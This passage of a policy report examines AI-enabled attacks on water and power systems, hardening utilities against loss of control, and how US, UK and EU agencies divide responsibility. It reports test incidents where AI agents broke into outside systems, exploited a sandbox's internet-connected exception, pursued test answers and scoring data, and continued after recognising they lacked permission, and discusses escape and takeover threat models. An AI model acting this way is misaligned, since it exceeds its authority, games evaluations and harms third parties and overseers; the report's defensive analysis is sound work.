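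In the most serious cases, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the models to attack a test target and had removed some of their usual safeguards. Anthropic had also connected its models to the internet by mistake. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. This is reassuring about a customer who uses Claude to write reports, but less so about cybersecurity tests, some of which simulate industrial systems. If a fictional water utility in such a test had the same name as a real one, an error like Opus 4.7's could lead an agent to target the real plant.

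An agent could also do damage without trying to. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used one of the company's internal services so heavily that it stopped working. Some old industrial controllers fail when they receive traffic their designers did not expect, so an agent only exploring a utility's network might stop a process by accident.

The response to the Hugging Face break-in needed both cybersecurity and AI safety expertise. OpenAI worked with outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to check its account of the intrusion, while METR and Redwood studied why the agents had behaved as they did. OpenAI's remedies included stronger isolation and tighter control of credentials, which are ordinary security measures, and training models to give up on an impossible task, which is alignment work. If the agents had broken into a water plant,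 its engineers could have closed the way in but not changed what the agents were trying to do.

### Hardening as protection against loss of control

These incidents support an argument that protecting infrastructure is AI safety work even under Lin and colleagues' definition, which excludes attacks by human hackers. If a misaligned AI system could do great harm by attacking power or water, making those services harder to attack and quicker to recover would limit the harm from loss of control. The utility would not need to know whether a person or an AI system was attacking, or why.

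Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, provide some support for this. They sort loss of control into three degrees by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop:

- A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and falls below the threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
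- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The Hugging Face break-in would presumably count as a deviation. An AI system that disabled hundreds of utilities could cause bounded loss of control, unless the utilities could keep water and power flowing by other means. Hardening utilities could therefore keep an incident in a less severe category even if it didn't prevent the AI system from going wrong.

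Stix and colleagues also argue that AI systems might still malfunction occasionally even if researchers solved alignment, so society needs limits on what AI systems can reach and emergency plans that are easy to carry out. Their argument is theoretical, with no probability estimates. They mostly discuss AI systems that organisations have chosen to deploy, and restricting the permissions of a utility's own AI does not keep out an agent that escapes from a laboratory.

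The benefit of hardening depends on two quantities. Let *r* be the share of the expected harm from loss of control that would come through infrastructure, and *k* the fraction of that harm that hardening would prevent. The total harm then falls by

r × k

If *r* were 20% and *k* were 50%, hardening would prevent 10% of the harm. If a more capable attacker reduced *k* to 10%, hardening would prevent only 2%. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has good estimates of either. The benefit would be smaller still if an AI system that failed to get into a power company did its damage another way.

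### Hardening against a far more capable attacker

Many of the defenses utilities use against hackers would be weak against an AI system far better at hacking than any person. Software updates fix known flaws, but OpenAI's agents used flaws that nobody had reported. Strong passwords don't stop an attacker who can get in without a password. Hundreds of agents can also look for a way in at once and share what they learn. Stix and colleagues add that an advanced AI system might get around technical barriers by manipulating people into giving it more access.

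Other measures depend less on outwitting the attacker. Skill at hacking is of little use against a controller with no network connection, unless someone connects it or carries harmful software in. A mechanical valve that opens when the pressure gets too high has no software to attack.

However, isolation only helps if the system is actually cut off. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI had restricted its agents' access but let them install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet, and the agents exploited that exception. Many utilities have a similar exception in the servers that pass data between their industrial systems and their offices. A plant that describes its controllers as isolated should check whether such a server can also carry commands.

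A clear notice on a utility's login page, saying that this is a real water system and off limits to tests, might work against AI agents, though not against criminals. When Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Such a notice would cost almost nothing, but it would be unwise to rely on it, since Mythos 5 ignored strong evidence that its targets were real and some of OpenAI's agents continued after recognising that they had no permission.

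Hardening is therefore most useful against AI systems roughly as capable as those of 2026, which can make mistakes and run out of time. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match its agents soon, so there may be many such systems. Against a far more capable AI system, the most promising defenses are physical limits and the ability to run a service without computers. Even those might only give people time to shut the AI system down.

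### Whether infrastructure is a likely route

Infrastructure is an obvious target for an AI system trying to cause widespread harm or stop people from responding to it. Power failures spread to hospitals, water and communications, and many of these systems are poorly defended. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, warn that in extreme cases people could lose both these services and the ability to restore them.

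An AI system also has reasons not to attack critical infrastructure. It runs in data centres that need electricity, cooling water and communications. *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), stresses this dependence for other reasons. A system trying to keep itself running would avoid causing a national blackout, at least until it had another source of power. It could still attack a distant grid, or threaten to.

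The behaviour seen so far suggests that utilities are unlikely targets. The agents in 2026 targeted technology companies to get test answers, credentials and information about scoring. According to Cilluffo and Sellers, Google also disclosed that its Gemini model had gained unauthorised access to three companies during testing, and Meta made a similar disclosure. A water plant has little that would help a model pass a test. Future systems with longer-lasting goals might pursue different things, so this evidence is a better guide to the next year or two than to the more distant future.

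Many of the worst outcomes that researchers fear would not involve an attack on infrastructure. A misaligned system might sabotage AI research, help make a biological weapon or gradually gain influence over governments, and hardening infrastructure would not prevent any of these. The argument for hardening is sound, but it justifies this only as one layer of protection against loss of control, alongside work on the models themselves.

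### When AI runs part of the plant

An AI system that a utility has installed can cause a blackout without breaking into anything, because it already has permission to be there. Cilluffo and Sellers write that many American utilities use AI to warn staff of equipment problems. If such a tool is wrong, staff can still ignore it. The danger is greater when an AI agent can change settings or take equipment offline by itself, because it might malfunction, exceed its authority or follow an attacker's instructions.

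In December 2025, CISA and other security agencies, nine in all from seven countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. One risk it covers is drift, in which a model of an industrial process gradually becomes less accurate. For example, a water treatment plant might train a model on several years of data to set its disinfectant dose. If a drought then changed the river's chemistry, the model could start recommending the wrong dose, even though its software was working as before. The agencies also warn that AI could lead a plant to bypass its safety processes.

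The utility can address drift by comparing the model's recommendations with measurements from the plant and retraining the model when the two diverge. Measures that keep out attackers, such as passwords, software updates and taking the plant off the internet, do nothing about drift.

Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still have. They argue that utilities are now adopting AI faster than they are learning to manage its risks. They write that a fault at a bank might cause a needless fraud alert, while one at a utility might cut off power or water. They expect AI to replace some human workers, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. They want safeguards in place before changing the systems becomes too expensive.

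### Fallback controls and human override

A fallback control keeps a process within safe limits when the main control fails. Human override lets an operator take over from an automatic system. Both work against failures as well as attacks because they respond to what the plant is doing, whatever the cause. For example, a separate device that limits how much disinfectant a pump can add to the water would prevent an overdose ordered by a hacker, an intruding AI agent or the plant's own model making an error after a drought.

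The table gives a rough judgement of how much several measures help. The columns on AI rest more on reasoning than on experience.

| Measure | Human hackers | AI agents like those of 2026 | A far more capable AI attacker | Failure of the utility's own AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and software updates | A lot | A lot against known flaws | Little | Not at all |
| Taking controllers off all outside networks | A lot | A lot | Some, unless people reconnect them | Not at all |
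| Separate physical limits | A lot | A lot | A lot, if nothing can change them remotely | A lot |
| Manual operation by trained staff | A lot | A lot | Some, if staff can trust their readings | A lot |

Fallback controls have to be independent of the system they protect. If an AI controller gives a dangerous command *f* times a year, and the fallback fails to stop a fraction *q* of them, harmful events happen at a rate of

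f × q

With one dangerous command a year and a fallback that fails one time in 100, the plant would average one harmful event a century. That calculation works for accidents, where the two failures are independent. An attacker who can reach both systems can disable the fallback first, so *q* is close to 1. The Triton attackers reached such a fallback, and hackers disabled some fallbacks on American controllers in 2026. A fallback on the same network as the AI controller may therefore give little protection against an intruder, even if it protects well against drift.

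Shutting down is also not always safe. A chemical plant can often stop when something goes wrong, but a water utility has to keep supplying its town. Cilluffo and Sellers therefore propose that essential services be able to keep running if their AI fails, an attacker takes it over, or staff have to disconnect it. The American utilities that switched to manual operation in July 2026 kept running under attack. NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance*, a summary of the nine agencies' advice, says that operators should include AI in their incident response plans, which would mean deciding beforehand who can disconnect it and how the plant will run afterwards.

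People worried about attacks and those worried about failures have reached similar conclusions. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by an industry group called the OT Cyber Coalition, is based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It argues that keeping services running should be a central aim of American AI security policy because of the threat of AI-enabled attacks. Pendleton and colleagues also argue for resilience, but mainly because of the risks of adopting AI.

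Human override depends on operators being able to use it. AI agents reached the controls in Booz Allen's laboratory within minutes, and faults on a power grid can spread in seconds, so automatic limits have to act first to give operators time to take over. The operators then need readings that neither the AI nor an attacker can alter, and enough practice to run the plant by hand. If a utility lets AI run its pumps at night and sends the night shift home, nobody will be there to switch to manual control.

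## Which public bodies are responsible

A utility that keeps its pumps running by hand after an attack still needs someone to tell it what happened and whether the attackers are likely to come back. Several public bodies share that work, along with the work of preventing the next attack. It divides into five tasks:

- testing AI models to see how well they can attack
- setting duties for the companies that develop the models
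- warning utilities and other operators
- setting duties for those operators
- responding to attacks

One agency is unlikely to be good at both measuring what an AI model can do and writing rules for a treatment plant, because the two tasks require different expertise. In the table, a gap means that nobody has the power or the means to do the task fully, and an overlap means that several bodies do it without a clear leader.

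| Task | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI, by agreement with developers; NSA, Treasury and CISA under the June 2026 order. Overlap | UK AISI, by agreement with developers | Developers test their own models; the AI Office can run its own tests |
| Setting duties for developers | California, and New York from 2027. Gap: no general federal duty | Gap: no general law on frontier models | AI Office |
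| Warning operators | CISA, NSA, FBI and the Treasury's clearinghouse. Overlap | National Cyber Security Centre | National response teams, with support from ENISA |
| Setting duties for operators | Sector regulators. Gap: water | Sector regulators. Gap: smaller operators | National authorities under the NIS2 directive. Gap: most small operators |
| Responding to attacks | CISA helps the victim and the FBI investigates. Gap: CISA has lost staff | National Cyber Security Centre helps the victim and police investigate | National response teams and police |

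Utility regulators generally have no authority over AI developers, and the bodies that test AI models don't regulate utilities. CISA comes closest to covering both areas because it helps design model tests and warns operators, but it has little power to give orders to developers or water plants.

### The American agencies

In April 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum that put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of the government-wide effort to protect infrastructure and made CISA the national coordinator, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The memorandum's text, published by the American Presidency Project, calls this protection a responsibility shared by every level of government and by the owners and operators. Sharing it is realistic because companies own much of the infrastructure,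 but it also means that no one in particular is accountable if a small utility does nothing.

CISA publishes warnings and guidance, and its regional staff advise operators. It can issue binding directives on cybersecurity only to civilian federal agencies, so a utility can ignore its advice.

The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence and protects military and classified systems. It often learns of foreign hackers first, and it was one of the agencies that issued the August warning about AI-written scripts, but it does not defend water companies' networks. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, who worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon, told Gizmodo that many people wrongly assume the military protects all American networks. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that the job of protecting civilian networks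 went to CISA.

The Treasury has long handled the security of banks and other financial companies. In 2026 it also took on Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, which covers every sector. CAISI, the former AI safety institute within NIST, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Trump AI innovation and security executive order* (2026).

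Sector regulators are the bodies that can give operators orders, and their powers vary widely. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves mandatory security standards for the high-voltage power grid, and a company that breaks them can be fined more than $1 million a day. These standards mostly leave out the local lines that carry power to homes. The Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to improve their security after a 2021 ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to stop delivering fuel to the East Coast.

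Homeland Security tried to connect AI developers to this system in November 2024 with a voluntary framework of roles and responsibilities for cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Developers, for example, were to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and operators were to keep people involved in decisions that AI could get wrong. The department wrote the framework with the AI safety board created by Biden's 2023 order, whose members included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, which removed the people best placed to promote the framework. It remains one of the few official American documents that set out responsibilities for both AI developers and infrastructure operators such as water plants.

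### The withdrawn water rule

The water sector has no equivalent of the power grid's standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water, tried to fill that gap in March 2023. State inspectors already visit water systems every few years to conduct sanitary surveys, which cover the equipment and how the utility operates it. The EPA reasoned that a plant's operational technology was part of its equipment, so it told states to include cybersecurity in the surveys and to make utilities correct serious weaknesses.

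The EPA presented this as an interpretation of existing rules, which let it skip the public consultation that a new rule needs. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the agency had in effect written a new rule without the required procedure, and that small utilities would bear the cost. A federal appeals court suspended the policy in July 2023, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

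The objections had some merit. An inspector who knows wells and storage tanks may not know how to judge a controller's settings. But the next month, hackers affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard began breaking into American industrial devices, including some at water utilities. Many of those devices still had their default passwords, which even an untrained inspector could have asked about. Because the surveys were years apart, inspectors would have caught only some of these devices in time.

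That leaves a 2018 law, which requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and to write an emergency plan. They must certify to the EPA that they have done both, but they do not have to submit the assessment or fix the problems they find. Most American water systems are too small for the law to apply.

AI made no difference to this dispute. If the EPA cannot require a utility to change a default password, it cannot require one to prepare for AI-written scripts. The federal government can still persuade, and President Trump has shifted more of the responsibility to states and towns. His March 2025 order encouraged them to invest in preparing for cyberattacks, bad weather and other hazards (Rubin, 2025, *President Trump Issues Executive Order Calling on State and Local Governments*).

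### CISA's cuts

A voluntary system needs people to do the persuading, and CISA has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. More than a thousand people left, including experts on AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The administration had asked Congress to cut $495 million from the agency's budget. Congress settled on a cut of about $300 million, McKay reports.

Politics explains much of this. Trump dismissed CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, in 2020 for saying publicly that the election had been secure. Axios' May 2026 article *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* cites a person familiar with Trump's thinking as saying that the president associates CISA with Krebs rather than with chemical plants or dams.

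The cuts came as AI models were becoming much better at hacking. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it briefed CISA and NIST. CISA would normally have taken the lead in deciding how infrastructure operators could benefit from such a model, but Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who advises the president, led the response instead. One industry source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game." CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, and other agencies received access to the model before it did.

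The government was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had built the model. In February the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found the designation unconstitutional. Several people declined to discuss Mythos with Axios because of the dispute, which probably also made it harder to get the model to utilities.

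In late August, a few weeks after the July attacks on water systems, CISA stopped offering infrastructure operators six kinds of free security assessment, saying they duplicated other services. James Lewis, a former American cyber diplomat, told McKay that many water utilities have about a dozen employees and that "one guy does cybersecurity in his spare time." A utility like that can't easily buy the same assessment elsewhere, so the change will make the remaining weaknesses harder to find.

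CISA has begun hiring again, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, has promised hundreds of new staff. Some will have a different background from the people who left. *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026) quotes Andersen as wanting "people that can pivot from day to day." Generalists suit an agency that cannot predict which sector hackers will attack next, but they are less useful to a plant manager who wants to know whether a particular pump controller can safely restart.

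Even if 300 recruits all worked on water, each would have to cover about 500 of the country's 152,000 systems. The administration has also proposed further cuts for 2027. McKay puts the proposed budget at about $2.49 billion, $386 million below the 2025 level, while Axios reported a cut of as much as $707 million and 766 jobs. The two figures probably start from different baselines. Congress has funded the government only until December 11, so the 2027 budget is still undecided.

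Some experts doubted that CISA was protecting infrastructure effectively even before the cuts. The criticism is fair, because many controllers were still exposed after years of CISA's advice. But it isn't clear that any agency could have done much better without the power to require repairs.

### The June 2 order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the administration's main attempt to assign these jobs. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has one part on defending computers and another on testing frontier models.

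For defence, the order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance for civilian agencies. It also directed CISA to give states and operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" easier access to security tools, which could include the most capable AI models where appropriate. The order directed the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle, in consultation with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber director. Until then, CISA had been the central agency for identifying and warning about flaws that attackers could use.

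The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design a classified test of how well AI models can attack computers, and set a threshold for the result. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building exceeds the threshold. The NSA's director decides after consulting others, and a model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model." Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners are meant to include companies that can strengthen infrastructure before attackers get a similar model.

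Each of these steps is voluntary for the developer. The order states that nothing in its testing section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order also doesn't explain how to choose the partners. That matters to utilities because Anthropic's first group of partners for Mythos Preview largely left out suppliers of industrial equipment.

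The order does not name CAISI, the body with the most experience of such testing. NIST's director, acting for the Commerce Department, has only a consulting role. Involving the NSA is sensible because it knows from its own work what a serious attack requires and can keep the test secret from people who would train a model to pass it. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the new process may build on CAISI's evaluations, but a developer could still end up giving the same model to two groups of government testers with different methods.

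Under the order, CISA has a part in the directives, the clearinghouse, a review of grants and the classified test. Andersen said that anyone could search the order for CISA's name and "see us all over that executive order." But CISA leads only the work on directives and tools, and the order provides no new money for any of it.

*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the Treasury knows the threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead a response to AI across the whole government. It also raises the question of what would happen if the 30 days ran out while testers and the developer still disagreed. Since the process is voluntary, the developer could apparently go ahead. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, until Trump objected that this would slow innovation.

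Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its power over exports of sensitive technology to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Another company had apparently warned that adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The department has only a consulting role in the voluntary process, but it used a compulsory power before that process existed. Export controls can keep a model from foreigners, but they weren't designed to decide whether it is safe to release at home. An American criminal could have kept using the two models.

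Gold Eagle can tell companies which flaws to fix first, but it too cannot make them do it, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). When Gold Eagle launched in July, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes.

### The task force without CISA

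In September Cairncross planned to extend a pilot scheme for the cybersecurity of water systems to other sectors (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House plans to take water cyber pilot into other sectors*). At the end of the month, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves." The accord may improve how developers manage their models, but it gave the federal government no general duty to enforce.

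On October 4 Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force." *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that its leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The director oversees the intelligence agencies, the commission enforces consumer protection and competition law, and neither normally deals with water plants. Yet the task force's stated job includes coordinating the government's dealings with critical infrastructure organisations, which had been CISA's job since 2018.

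CISA was missing from the announcement, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported. By November 2, CISA was still absent from public discussion of the group. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA may be helping in private, but an operator who wants to report a suspicious AI agent needs a publicly named contact. An industry source had already told Axios that CISA's cuts and uncertain future made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with.

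CISA published its own plan, *CISA 2030*, in late October. Under the plan, the agency is to strengthen operational technology, help operators see what equipment they have and detect unusual behaviour on it, and equip advisers in its ten regional offices. According to *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026), CISA also plans to lead national analysis and coordination on securing new technologies, including "superintelligence." The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, so this presumably covers today's models. The agency and the task force therefore both claim to coordinate on AI security.

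*CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reports that the plan mentions AI only briefly. A utility that knows what equipment it has and notices odd commands is better protected against any intruder, so this is less of a failing than it sounds. The larger doubt is whether CISA has the people to carry out the plan. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency set a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November it also told staff what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond.

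The agency has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. His latest nominee, Michael LoSapio, is the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir and was due before a Senate committee on November 19. *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a White House statement from November 26, describes the administration's work as coordinated across the government. By then, a water utility's manager could reasonably have turned to CISA, the EPA, the Treasury's clearinghouse, the national cyber director or the task force for help with AI threats.

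### Britain

Britain has a simpler arrangement. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the science and technology department, studies what AI models can do. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, tracks what hackers are doing and advises organisations on how to protect themselves. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it said the institute would build on the centre's expertise.

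For example, the institute's tests of AI agents on a simulated industrial network measure how far a model can get, which is a question for AI researchers. The NCSC makes judgements such as whether real attackers are likely to use the model, which sectors they would choose and what an operator should do about it. Its May 2025 assessment of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027 warned of a widening gap between organisations that can keep up with AI-enabled attacks and those that cannot.

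The NCSC also helps victims of serious attacks. Because it is part of an intelligence agency, it can use secret information about foreign hackers when it advises a power company, whereas the United States splits this work between the NSA and CISA. But some companies may hesitate to show their systems to an intelligence agency.

Sector regulators, unlike these two bodies, can fine utilities up to £17 million. They enforce regulations from 2018 that require operators of essential services to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents. The Drinking Water Inspectorate supervises water companies in England, and the energy regulator Ofgem helps to supervise electricity and gas. These regulators have the authority that the EPA lacked, but not over every utility. The regulations cover water suppliers that serve at least 200,000 people and, in Great Britain, electricity generators with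 a capacity of at least two gigawatts.

The government described the British power plant that shut down for four days in July 2026 as a "small-scale energy generator," so it was probably below the threshold unless it belonged to a larger company that qualified. The threshold is reasonable if the aim is to prevent a national blackout, because the grid can lose a small plant without trouble. It makes less sense against attackers who can use AI to target many small plants at once. A bill the government introduced in November 2025 proposed to cover more companies, including data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computers.

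Britain's main gap is in its powers over AI developers. The AI Security Institute tests models only with developers' consent. It can publish its findings and advise ministers, but it cannot make a developer delay a release or add a safeguard. A developer that fell out with the British government could stop sharing its models.

### The European Union

No American or British body that tests AI models has powers comparable to the EU's. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission can demand information from a developer and test its model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk and, as a last resort, to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

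National authorities, rather than the AI Office, supervise power and water companies. A separate law, the NIS2 directive, requires each member state to name these authorities and to set up a response team that helps victims. Companies in 18 sectors have to manage their cyber risks. After a serious incident they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The directive mostly exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover of no more than €10 million, so it often doesn't cover small water suppliers. British and American rules often leave them out too. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many missed the deadline.

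ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, links these national bodies. It publishes threat assessments, runs a database of software flaws and supports the network of response teams. It can't give orders to utilities or national authorities. EU countries have kept control of national security, so the EU has no counterpart to the NSA.

Suppose hackers use a chatbot to plan an attack that cuts off water in a Dutch city. The water company reports the attack to the Dutch authorities under NIS2. If the disruption is serious enough and the developer learns that its model was involved, the developer reports to the AI Office. The Dutch response team knows which controllers failed, and the AI Office knows what the hackers asked the model. Each would benefit from the other's report. For example, the hackers' requests could show which plants they were studying next. But the separate legal duties do not by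 themselves ensure that the two bodies share their reports in time.

Responsibility is also divided in the United States, though less severely. A developer covered by California's AI law reports a critical incident to the state's emergency services office, while a hacked water company would normally call CISA or the FBI.

The EU also regulates manufacturers through its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital parts, including industrial controllers. From September 2026, manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are using, and the main requirements apply from December 2027. In time, the Act should reduce the number of controllers shipped with a default password, but it will do little for those that operators installed 15 years ago.

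### CISA as the lead agency

The most familiar proposal for the United States comes from former officials, who want to give the lead back to CISA. Jen Easterly, a former director, wants the agency to work with AI developers, software makers, operators and other countries to fix the most important flaws before attackers find them. Suzanne Spaulding, who ran the office that became CISA, told Axios that the agency should help write the national plan rather than "wait to be given marching orders." Their main reason is that CISA already has relationships with operators in every sector, which a new body would need years to build.

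In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government designate AI as its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The sector would include frontier models and their weights, data centres and specialised chips. The group argues that so many services now depend on a few models that one attack on them could spread across several other sectors. It chose CISA because the agency already manages eight sectors and coordinates across departments.

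Designation as a critical infrastructure sector would give AI companies access to federal help that is often free, such as threat intelligence and incident response. This is mainly AI security, meaning the protection of AI systems, so it would help a water plant only indirectly. CISA has just stopped giving utilities six kinds of free assessment. If the agency's budget did not grow, the new sector, which would include some of the richest companies in the world, would compete with rural water districts for the help that is left.

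Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, thinks frontier models will one day count as critical infrastructure, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. He notes that the space and cloud computing industries have asked for the same status. He also predicts that agencies will fight over who leads on AI security, given how prominent the Commerce and Treasury departments have become.

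### An AI institute or the White House

Another option is to put CAISI, or a successor to it, in charge. The case for this is clearest for model testing. CAISI has agreements with the main developers, its staff know how to measure a model's abilities, and it is part of NIST, which wrote the government's guidance on operational technology. In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro propose that agencies and developers test models together against realistic attacks. Under their plan, NIST and CISA would keep security frameworks up to date, and Congress would provide $500 million in matching credits for using frontier models to find and fix flaws in important systems.

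Kertai and Castro argue that the US government has concentrated on protecting AI systems and neglected attacks made with AI. They describe CAISI as an example of the focus on protecting AI systems, which is only partly fair, since its agreements with developers also cover what models could do for an attacker. They do not propose putting CAISI in sole charge, and it would be poorly suited to that role. Its parent agency, NIST, writes standards and runs laboratories, but doesn't have staff available around the clock to help utilities.

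The Brennan Center would go further than voluntary testing. It points out that only Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. Such a body could fill the gap in federal duties for developers, and having its own statute would make it harder to influence in the way the June order reportedly was. According to press reports cited by the Brennan Center, the investor David Sacks helped persuade Trump to delay that order and dropped his opposition once the review period fell from 90 days to 30. AI companies would also lobby Congress over what the statute said, however.

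A White House coordinator has the advantage of being able to bring several departments together. Tatyana Bolton, who runs an industry coalition on operational technology, wants the national cyber director's office to help operators that lack the means to defend themselves. Cilluffo and Sellers also want federal leadership on AI with clear accountability for infrastructure. The main objection came from Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director, who told Axios that meetings with company leaders achieve little without people behind the scenes who turn them into policy and talk to operators about how it would work in practice. He thinks this work requires agencies like CISA and NIST.

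These proposals could be combined fairly easily, despite the dispute over who should be responsible. CAISI and the NSA could test models, CISA could warn operators and help them after an attack, and the national cyber director could settle disputes between the agencies. Britain manages with a similar split and no single lead agency. For this to work in the United States, CISA would need more staff, and someone would have to make sure that worrying test results and developers' incident reports reached the utilities concerned.

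None of these arrangements would let the federal government require a water utility to secure its controllers. The American Water Works Association, one of the groups that fought the EPA's policy in court, has supported a different solution. Under a bill introduced in Congress in 2024 and again in 2025, an independent body of water experts would write cybersecurity standards, and the EPA would approve and oversee them, much as federal regulators do for the power grid. Utilities would be more likely to accept rules from people who have run a treatment plant, although an industry body might make the rules too weak. The smallest systems would probably still need public money to comply.

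## Whether the two kinds of work help or crowd out each other

Whichever agency leads the defense against AI-enabled attacks will need people who understand both AI models and computer intrusions. Researchers who study loss of control need many of the same people, and the two kinds of work share some funders. People in the field disagree about whether protecting infrastructure strengthens the rest of AI safety or takes effort, money and attention from subjects such as alignment and bias.

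### Shared tests and people

The two kinds of work overlap most clearly in testing. The British AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk, including cyber misuse and autonomous systems. The institute's cyber researchers study how AI could help people attack targets including critical national infrastructure. When the institute wrote the agenda, they had built more than 80 automated tests and were planning simulated company and industrial networks like those the institute has since used to compare models.

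The institute's autonomous systems researchers want to know whether a model could escape human control. In one test they proposed, an AI agent would try to break into a developer's computers and copy a model's parameters. They intended to work on it with the cyber team, possibly using simulated networks. Breaking into an AI company takes many of the same skills as breaking into a power company's offices, so one test can inform both kinds of research.

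The AI Security Institute uses this overlap in recruiting. In its job notice *Cyber Security researcher*, it describes cyber capabilities as "common bottlenecks" in other dangers, including those from biological weapons and autonomous systems. Several of the outcomes safety researchers fear would presumably be much harder for a model to cause if it could not hack.

AI safety and infrastructure protection can share work on measuring attacks more easily than work on preventing them. Alignment researchers can use a simulated network to see what an agent can do, but it is less useful for learning what the agent would try to do outside a test. It also doesn't help a water utility replace a controller without interrupting service.

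### Resilience on the research agendas

Cyber defence has been on at least one AI safety agenda since 2021 and has recently become more prominent. In April 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries to agree on priorities. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), combined agendas from the UK institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, NIST and others. It sorted research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling those systems after release.

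Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) added societal resilience as a fourth area in the next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, because, they explain, the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. Their cyber priorities include harder tests of what models can do, AI tools that favour defenders, shared reporting of serious incidents, and faster patching of flaws, including those in critical infrastructure. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, among others, so support for this work extends across rival companies and countries.

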